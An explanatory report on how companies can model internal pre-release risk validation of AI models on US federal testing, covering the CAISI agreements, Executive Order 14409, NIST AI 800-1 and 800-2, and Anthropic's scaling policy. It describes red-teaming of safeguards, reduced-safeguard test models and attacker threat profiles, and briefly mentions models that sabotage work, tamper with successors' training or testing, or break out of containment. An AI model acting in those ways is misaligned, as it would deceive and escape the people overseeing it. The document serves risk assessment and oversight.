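# Internal Risk Validation for AI Models, Modelled on US Federal Pre-Release Testing

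## How the US government tests AI models before release

Internal risk validation is how an AI company checks, before it lets outsiders use a new model, whether the model is dangerous and whether the company's own tests were good enough to tell. In the United States, companies have begun to model this work on the government's tests. Federal testers signed their first agreements with AI developers in August 2024, and since June 2026 a second process, much of it secret, has covered the models most capable of cyberattack. A company that copies federal methods hopes to find what a federal tester would find, but early enough to act on it. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies also agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and board oversight, and they have until the end of December to form the team and hire the auditor,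 according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Models, evaluations and validation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. Because it is not built for one job, its developers do not know in advance everything it can do and have to test it to find out.

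An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a defined scoring method. To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, testers might build a practice network with known weaknesses, connect the model to it along with the usual hacking tools, let it try twenty times and count the successes. The network, the tools, the number of tries and the rule for what counts as a success are all parts of the evaluation, and changing any of them can change the score. Pre-release testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the company makes it available to outside users. Testing at this stage matters because a company can delay an unreleased model or add filters to it far more easily than it can withdraw one that customers already depend on.

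In internal validation, people who neither built the model nor ran its tests check whether the tests were sound and support the testers' conclusion. Suppose the model in the example failed all twenty times and the test team concluded that it cannot attack networks. That conclusion could be wrong even if the score of zero is accurate, so a validator would check whether the model had the tools a real attacker would give it, whether a human expert could have broken into that practice network, and whether the logs show a software fault that stopped the model at its first step every time.

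Federal pre-release tests are evaluations in this sense. Government testers run their own tests on the model, and the published documents don't describe them reviewing a company's test records or vouching for them. A federal result that contradicts the company's result is still strong evidence that the company's tests missed something, which is why companies care about matching federal results. But even a perfect copy of the federal tests is an evaluation that somebody still needs to validate.

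### The federal testing centre and its agreements

The main civilian tester is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, which PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* describes as an office for defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on how to reduce them. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

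The latest change of name follows a government-wide change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its correspondence, communications and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The next day, NIST staff edited the agency's general page on AI, which was first posted in 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. Federal documents have since used the terms "SI systems" and "SI evaluations". A current NIST draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra help a model gives to a person attempting something. In NIST documents, "SI" now means what "AI" meant before the order.

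CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The centre later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

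On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official account of what such agreements involve. Government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of AI national security experts that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use tasks and data that they could not show to the company's staff.

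The developers also "frequently" hand over reduced-safeguard models, meaning versions with their refusals and filters weakened or removed. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, which complicates internal tests as well. If an ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the refusal worked that day but not whether the model could have written the program. Anyone who later gets around the refusals will have whatever ability the test failed to measure. Removing the safeguards first lets testers measure that ability more accurately, and a separate test can then show how well the safeguards hold. NIST did not say that developers always do this, and it did not name those that do or the models they supplied.

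By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that their developers had not released. NIST gave no breakdown between tests before and after release, so it is unclear from this total how many models were tested before release.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI's current mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also evaluates foreign systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It has announced assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which anyone can download. A company looking for worked examples of a federal evaluation will find them more easily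 in these assessments than in the testing of unreleased American models, which is confidential.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In spring 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos demonstrated that it could carry out cyberattacks. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, helped lead the White House response and later implemented the order that followed, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers testing models before release.

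Under this section of the order, the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry out the section. They had to consult several White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the director of NIST. NIST's role is therefore advisory, and the section does not mention its testing centre, CAISI. The federal government thus has two routes into pre-release testing, CAISI's agreements and the process under the order, with different agencies in charge of each.

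Clause (a) requires the agencies to set up and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models' scores. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model, but the NSA director has the final say either way. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no criteria for what is appropriate.

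Clause (a) covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under this clause, though CAISI could still test it for biological risk under an agreement. The clause describes the benchmarking process as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too, and nobody has published a number for it.

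Clause (b) requires the agencies to design, with AI developers, a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to pass the model to "other trusted partners", subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Finally, the developer can work with the government to choose those trusted partners, the organisations that get a covered model before its general release.

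The 30 days are counted back from the day the company plans to give the model to its trusted partners, though press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before release. Under the order, the government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else. The order doesn't set the length of the partners' head start, so a company can't plan its launch by counting back a month from the public release date. The head start is meant to let the partners strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 of the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of the operators the government wants to reach.

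Clause (b) gives the agencies no power to stop a release, and it does not require them to report their findings to the developer or finish within the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service listed three ways models might slip past a voluntary scheme like this: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

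Clause (c) is meant to reassure the industry. Under it, nothing in section 3 may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, but the government's other legal powers are unchanged. Within weeks of the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models. The shutdown, which lasted nineteen days by the count in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), is one reason some observers doubt that the process is voluntary in practice.

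### The August framework

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people in and around the industry expected to read the framework. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

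The next day the White House held a staff-level meeting to take companies through the document. Nvidia staff took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who heard about the meeting and spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the fullest account, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the model, with no single office in charge.

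At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A model can change considerably in its last weeks of training, so early tests may not reflect what customers get. This timing is harder to reconcile with the order, which refers to models "under development" and gives the government its turn before the trusted partners. Late findings also leave less time to fix problems.

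The framework leaves out open models. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone can then download and modify it. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), citing its own sources, also reported the exclusion, "at least for now". Axios added that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would have had no reason to volunteer for testing. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The exclusion also covers American open models, whose developers would benefit most from a test before release because they cannot recall the weights after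 publishing them.

Even the companies at the meeting have had to rely on memory for what the final document says, because officials did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios's *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Five weeks after the meeting, Axios's sources still did not know how a company was supposed to approach the government, who would review its model or which models counted as covered. One of them said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The sources also said the final version had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

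If that account of the definition is right, the order and the framework define covered models differently. Under the order, a model is covered if the NSA director finds that it exceeds a threshold of cyber capability. The framework, as the sources remember it, refers to national security risks in general. People outside the process can't tell whether the broader wording is only a summary for companies without clearances, with the real test still in the classified benchmark, or whether officials wanted room to call in models for other reasons.

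Several groups have tried to get the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, posted a coalition letter on 9 September urging the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A day later, CBS News found that the White House still had not done so. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the administration had set up the process without any legal authority. That is the plaintiff's view, though the order cites no particular statute and rests on the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws".

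The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It refused on 30 October and provided an index of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. Seven pages can hold definitions, security terms and a procedure, but hardly a testing method as well, so a company that obtained the framework would probably still not know how the government tests AI models.

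Another 28 records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners with clearance for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government was already treating at least one model as covered, and approving who could use it, before it had settled the rules. According to the index, the government drew the partners from confidential customer lists it had received. A company preparing for this step can start by working out which of its customers run critical infrastructure.

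The government's grounds for withholding the framework included the exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed contained no court ruling on these grounds. Cairncross lost his post in November to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. No text of the framework had appeared by early December 2026.

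### What a company can copy

A company that wants its own tests to catch what a federal test would catch can copy a fair amount of the federal method, because CAISI publishes practice guides and some of its evaluations, and the order sets out the steps before a release. But the company cannot see the cyber benchmark or the score that makes a model covered unless the agencies decide to share them.

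De Mooy points out that US export-control rules have for decades published their thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption product or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. Exporters could therefore work out their own obligations. She proposes the same arrangement for AI, with a public screen based on computing power or capability and secret tests behind it. No such screen exists yet, so a developer has to choose its own cyber threshold and compare its model's scores with that. It can find out whether the NSA director would have set the same threshold only by submitting the model and asking.

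## What an internal framework contains and which federal guidance each part follows

An internal framework is the document in which a company records the cyber threshold and its other decisions before it tests a model. It has eight parts. The company starts with risk identification, a list of who might misuse the model and how. Capability tests then measure whether the model could help those people. The company sets a threshold, the result at which it will act, before anyone has seen the scores. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the model's refusals and filters. Containment covers the computers used for testing, since a model that is good at breaking into networks may also break out of a badly built test. In independent checks, which include internal validation, other people review the tests and the conclusion. The last two parts are the release decision and disclosure, in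 which the company tells outsiders what it found and did.

Early mistakes affect later steps. If the company never listed ransomware gangs as likely users, it will have no test of whether the model can do what a gang would want, and no score to compare with a threshold. A validator who looks only at the tests will miss the omission.

### The seven objectives of NIST AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers most of what an internal framework contains. It is a voluntary guide for developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It addresses deliberate misuse but not accidents. NIST sets seven objectives and, for each, lists practices, advice on carrying them out, and the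 records that would show a company had done so.

Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, mainly from similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each covering an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the harm that would result. A criminal gang and a foreign state that both want to automate the search for software flaws get separate profiles. For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond that of the tools attackers already have.

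Under Objective 2, the developer decides in advance which safeguards each expected capability would need, why those would be enough, and what it will do if later measurements show that they aren't. This is the closest AI 800-1 comes to setting a threshold. The document gives no score or acceptable level of risk, because NIST leaves that to the developer's "organizational risk tolerances".

Objective 3, protecting the model from unauthorised access, applies only if theft would increase the risk of misuse. The developer assesses its security, including against threats from its own staff, and might require two people to approve access to the weights. If a model is safe only while it stays secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

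Objective 4, measuring misuse risk, includes one practice on testing capabilities and another on red-teaming safeguards, in which a team tries to defeat them as an attacker would. Under Objective 5, the developer puts its safeguards in place, estimates the remaining risk, and considers changing or delaying the release if it can't manage that risk. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release, and a wider margin where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain.

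Objective 6 applies after release. The developer watches for misuse, prepares its response to incidents, protects people who report problems, promises not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith, and pays rewards for reports of flaws. Objective 7 covers disclosure. The developer regularly publishes reports on its tests and safeguards, shares threat profiles with other developers, and reports verified misuse to incident databases and other third parties.

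For internal validation, the lists of records are probably the most useful part of the document. For every capability test, NIST recommends keeping a description detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it and an analysis of how the test tasks relate to the threat profile. With both, a validator could do much of the work of deciding whether a score of zero is meaningful. But none of the seven objectives includes a check of the first group's work by a second group inside the company. NIST wants red teams to be independent of the developer and sees a role for outside auditors, but goes little further.

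### A draft since January 2025

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and adapted the advice to open models. NIST cited Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, as part of the basis for the second draft. President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft came out.

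By early December 2026, NIST had not published a final version of Draft NIST AI 800-1, replaced it or withdrawn it. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends on 15 March 2025, when the comment period closed. A later NIST concept paper on security controls for AI still listed the draft among the documents the controls would build on, as ExecutiveGov reported.

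A company can still follow the draft, which remains the broadest public federal guide to misuse risk. It should cite the version and date and shouldn't present the result as compliance with a federal standard. NIST offers the practices as examples and accepts alternatives if the company explains why they work just as well.

### The other federal documents

Several other documents cover individual parts of a framework. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), finalized in July 2024, covers risk identification and is much broader than AI 800-1. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that it suggests more than 200 actions in twelve risk categories. The categories include weapons information, privacy, bias and "confabulation", the confident invention of false answers.

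For capability tests, CAISI published the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary best practices for tests that are run and scored automatically. The draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, also applies to capability tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers the statistics of test scores.

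The newest guidance covers containment. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits during training or testing, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A separate draft, SP 800-239, covers the security of AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, with the operator responsible for most of it.

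The table matches these documents, and the secret ones from the executive order, to the eight parts.

| Part of the framework | What the company does | Federal source and status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Lists likely attackers and the harm they could do | AI 800-1, Objective 1: draft. Generative AI Profile: final |
| Capability tests | Measures what the model can do | AI 800-1, Objective 4: draft. AI 800-2: draft. SP 2400-801: draft. Cyber benchmark under Order 14409: classified |
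| Thresholds | Sets the result at which it will act | AI 800-1, Objective 2: draft, with no levels. AI 800-3: published, statistics only. Covered-model threshold: classified |
| Safeguard tests | Tries to get past refusals and filters | AI 800-1, Objective 4: draft |
| Containment | Keeps the model inside the test and safe from theft | October 2026 incident practices: final, voluntary. AI 800-1, Objective 3: draft. SP 800-239: draft |
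| Independent checks | Has other people examine tests and conclusions | No dedicated document. Advice on outside auditors in AI 800-1 (draft) and in the incident practices (final) |
| Release decision | Decides whether, when and to whom to release | AI 800-1, Objective 5: draft. August framework: unpublished |
| Disclosure | Reports tests, safeguards and incidents | AI 800-1, Objective 7: draft. Reporting advice in the incident practices: final |

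The table has no row for Objective 6 because that objective begins after release. A company should still include what it learns from real misuse in the threat profiles for its next model.

The secret documents concern the tests, the threshold and the release decision, the parts where a company would most like to know what the government will conclude. Independent checks have the least support in the federal guidance. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices recommend that organisations bring in outside auditors to assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. Such an audit examines how well a company contains its agents, so an auditor could approve everything even if the capability tests were worthless.

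### Method, subject matter, threshold and testing conditions

A company that claims to follow federal testing could mean that it follows the method, the subject matter, the threshold or the testing conditions. In the example of a hacking test on a practice network, the method is how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and how testers score it. The subject matter is network attacks. The threshold is the number of successes at which the company will act. The testing conditions include a version of the model without refusals, tasks the developer has never seen, and testers from outside the company.

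The method is the easiest part to copy today. AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 describe it in some detail, and CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models show it in use. AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, though, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other types of test later.

A company can also copy the topics of federal testing, but not the actual tasks that government testers use in classified settings. The appendices to AI 800-1 apply its objectives to the cyber, biological and chemical risks that CAISSI now concentrates on. The draft as a whole also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people made without their consent. A company that took its list only from CAISSI's current mandate would miss these.

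A company cannot currently copy a federal threshold, because the cyber threshold is secret and AI 800-1 does not set one. Two companies could follow every practice in the AI 800-1 draft, get identical scores and still reach opposite decisions.

Developers can reproduce some federal testing conditions more easily than others. A developer can remove the refusals from its own model at least as easily as a federal tester can. Giving the model an unfamiliar test is harder, because the developer's staff chose the training data and often wrote the test. AITE, a programme NIST opened in summer 2026, could help with this. Defense One (2026) reported that it would test submitted models on original datasets unavailable to the public, with a first round starting in August. However, AITE is meant to measure general ability, so its held-out tests may not cover weapons or hacking.

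### Anthropic's policy beside the federal guidance

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, ten months before NIST published its first draft of AI 800-1. Much of the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is consistent with AI 800-1 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The company identifies specific threats, tests its models against them, red-teams its safeguards, pays outsiders to find flaws, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and gives staff a protected way to report breaches of the policy.

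Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers known weapons that a person with basic training could make with the model's help, and the other covers new weapons that would otherwise take scarce experts. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage the work they do. The fourth covers systems that could automate research, above all AI research. None covers cyberattack, which is the only subject of the government's classified threshold, so the two sets don't overlap, even though Anthropic's own Mythos prompted the order. Anthropic can still assess cyber risk, because the four threats are only the minimum for its Risk Reports, but the policy has no level of hacking ability at which the company has said it will act.

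Anthropic goes well beyond the federal draft on sabotage and automated research, as the draft covers people who misuse a model, not a model that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic therefore also has to assess some models that it uses only internally, where a model might tamper with the training or testing of its successors. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows a chapter on misaligned models that makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail. It also has a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment, which is hardly an independent check.

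Anthropic and NIST also treat marginal risk differently. AI 800-1 applies to the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, including existing AI models. If every developer measures risk this way, each new model can look nearly harmless beside its rivals while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic commits to estimating the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, a protection that a company would miss if it copied only the federal draft. Anthropic can still argue that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body).

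The policy has become looser in another respect. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to do the latter unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. NIST's draft is no stricter, since it only has the developer "determine whether" to modify or delay a release.

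The policy is also less specific about tests than it used to be. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found several breaches. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability. The company could find these breaches because the old policy set a fixed interval and a definite margin to test for. In version 3.4, the company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That may well be right, given how fast tests go out of date, but it gives a validator less to check against. An outside reviewer now reviews compliance about once a year, but only to see whether the company followed its procedures.

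Anyone who borrows from the policy should note the version number, because Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. The May update rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

### Banks, hospitals and software firms that only deploy models

Most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model, and AI 800-1 advises them in a chapter on the roles of other organisations. NIST notes that an application can inherit risks from the model underneath it, and that the deployer's choices of safeguards, setting and purpose change those risks. It advises deployers to start from the information the developer shares and to concentrate on Objectives 5 and 6, which cover safeguards before release and monitoring afterwards.

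A bank that uses a commercial model for its customer service chat has no access to the weights and usually can't get a version without refusals. It therefore can't measure the model's underlying ability to write attack software and has to rely on the developer's published tests for that. It can test its own product by checking whether customers can get the assistant to ignore its instructions, which accounts and tools the assistant can reach, and what staff do when the monitoring flags something. The bank then bases its release decision on its own estimate of the remaining risk, following the steps in Objective 5. People who didn't build the assistant can validate that estimate, just as they would at an AI company.

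AI 800-1 suits a hospital less well because it leaves out accidental harm, and a hospital's main worry is probably that the model gives a doctor wrong information. The Generative AI Profile is a better source for the list of risks. For the tests, a hospital could look at AI 200-2, a NIST draft of August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October, according to NIST (2026). CAISI also had a project on the obstacles to adopting AI agents in health care, finance and education. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* quoted Stevie Bergman, a NIST official, as saying in May that adopters need to be able to work out "which is best for my use cases".

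A software firm that downloads an open model and trains it further on its own data becomes what NIST calls a downstream model adapter. Further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards, so the developer's test results no longer apply to the product. The firm should repeat the capability and safeguard tests in Objective 4. Because it also holds the weights, Objective 3 applies too if the model is dangerous enough and not already available for anyone to download.

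All three depend on the deployer being told when something goes wrong upstream. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendor responsibilities. A deployer can act on that without waiting for further guidance by contractually requiring the vendor to report incidents and to announce model changes before they take effect.

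### Laws, contracts and international commitments

Following federal guidance doesn't fulfill a company's legal duties, and state laws use their own definitions. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while laws such as California's SB 53 define that term or similar ones with specific thresholds, so Anthropic deals with those laws in separate compliance documents. Another company could put everything into one framework, but it would have to reopen the whole document whenever a state law changed. Keeping one set of test records and writing a separate account of them for each law seems better, as long as somebody checks that the accounts agree.

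Voluntary guidance can also become binding. Federal procurement rules already require contractors to apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and Mondaq expects that the data centre draft could enter contracts in the same way. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile extends its general cybersecurity framework to organisations that build, buy or use AI. Nobody has to adopt the profile, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a yardstick for reasonable care. A company that departs from a NIST draft should therefore record its reasons.

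NIST suggests that companies operating abroad align their public reports with commitments developers have already made, including the G7 code of conduct for advanced AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit.

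## Choosing and running tests of dangerous capabilities

Federal guidance covers capability tests more than any other part of an internal framework. Much of the work comes before anyone runs the model. The test team takes one threat profile, identifies the step where the attacker it describes currently gets stuck, and builds tasks that show whether the model would get the attacker past that step.

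### From an attacker to a task

For chemical and biological weapons, NIST describes three non-state attackers in an appendix to AI 800-1: an organised violent group with some money and possibly a laboratory, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. States form a separate category because they already have experts and facilities. For each attacker, the team records scientific experience, time, access to materials, and skill with AI models. The last is easy to overlook, but someone who can retrain a stolen model will get far more out of it than someone who can only prompt it.

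The team then asks what currently stops the attacker. The obstacle may be technical (a lack of hands-on laboratory skill), operational (a lack of premises or money, or suppliers who screen their customers) or motivational (the attacker thinks the project is hopeless or fears being caught). Because a model can explain a laboratory procedure but can't provide a laboratory, it might greatly help a group that has premises but no scientist, but do little for a lone actor without premises. NIST suggests ranking scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the attacker could already do, and how likely models are to overcome the obstacle. Few companies know much about real weapons plots, so NIST expects government agencies to supply some of the profiles. A company without that help can consult outside specialists and should record any disagreements among them.

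For cyberattacks, NIST looks at how a model would change attackers' output. The model could automate slow work so that a gang attacks more victims, raise the share of attacks that succeed, or enable people who couldn't attack before. In NIST's example, a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack needs. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so attackers can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is a quarter of the harm that this type of attack already causes. NIST acknowledges that real effects will be less neat, because the extra targets may be harder to break into and easier attacks may draw in more attackers. The calculation still helps a team decide what to test. Automating a task that takes up 2% of the time would add only about 2% more attacks, so it probably doesn't deserve an expensive evaluation unless the difficulty of that task is also what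 stops amateurs from attacking.

Suppose the profile is a ransomware gang that buys its tools and can't break into well-defended networks without paying for newly discovered software flaws. The team wants to know whether the model could find such flaws for the gang, and must decide how reliable the model would need to be. If the gang can practise on its own copy of the software, a model that succeeds one time in ten is good enough, because twenty independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. If every failed attempt on a live network might set off an alarm, that success rate is too low. The team should therefore use the scenario to set the number of attempts the test allows, and write that number down before it sees any results.

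The team next chooses the tasks, which usually can't be the crime itself. NIST distinguishes tasks by how closely they resemble the real misuse, which determines what the team can conclude from a pass or a failure.

| Type of task | General example | What the result can tell the team |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Authorised attempt to break into a real system | Both success and failure are direct evidence |
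| Safe stand-in | Making a harmless substance with similar technical properties | Nearly as direct, if experts agree that the stand-in is about as hard |
| One step of the chain | Fixing a simple fault in a piece of malicious software | Failure suggests the model can't manage the whole chain; success shows much less |
| Similar skills | Puzzles from a hacking competition | Mainly how the model compares with other models or with people |
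| Easier task | Spotting flaws in short snippets of code | Failure is reassuring; success settles nothing |

NIST recommends starting with cheap tests, for the reason given at the bottom of the table. A model that can't do the easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the hard one, so the team can stop there. If the cheap test is inconclusive or worrying, the team moves on to a more expensive and realistic one. In chemistry and biology, cheap tests are largely no longer enough, because leading models often match human experts on the easier tasks. A team that tests a frontier model in these fields should expect to need all the costlier methods NIST lists. These include written tasks marked by specialists, questioning by specialists who approach the model as an attacker might, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

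Cyber ability is easier to measure directly, since a practice network or a program with planted flaws is close to a real target and testing on it harms nobody. Competition puzzles are more popular but less informative. Puzzle writers design them to be small, solvable and entertaining, so NIST treats them as a way to compare models, not to estimate real hacking ability. NIST also wants cyber tests to cover a broad range of skills, because skill at finding memory errors is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems. The tests also need enough hard items that a strong model can't reach the top score.

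### AI 800-2 from objectives to report

Most teams will use automated benchmarks at some point, and AI 800-2 is the federal guide to them. NIST took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The draft is still worth following. According to NIST, it reflects the centre's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading US developers, which makes it the closest public account of how federal testers run a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), written by nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union, builds on the draft. It is meant for outside evaluators, but an internal team has to take the same steps.

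AI 800-2 begins with setting objectives and choosing benchmarks. The team states why it is testing and exactly which ability it wants to measure. "Can the model, without human help, find and use a flaw in common network software?" is specific enough for a validator to check whether the test measures it, while "Can the model hack?" is too vague. The team then surveys existing benchmarks, reads a sample of the questions by hand, and drops any benchmark on which the strongest models all score near the top. It also looks for human scores, since a model's 10% could be weak or impressive depending on how specialists do.

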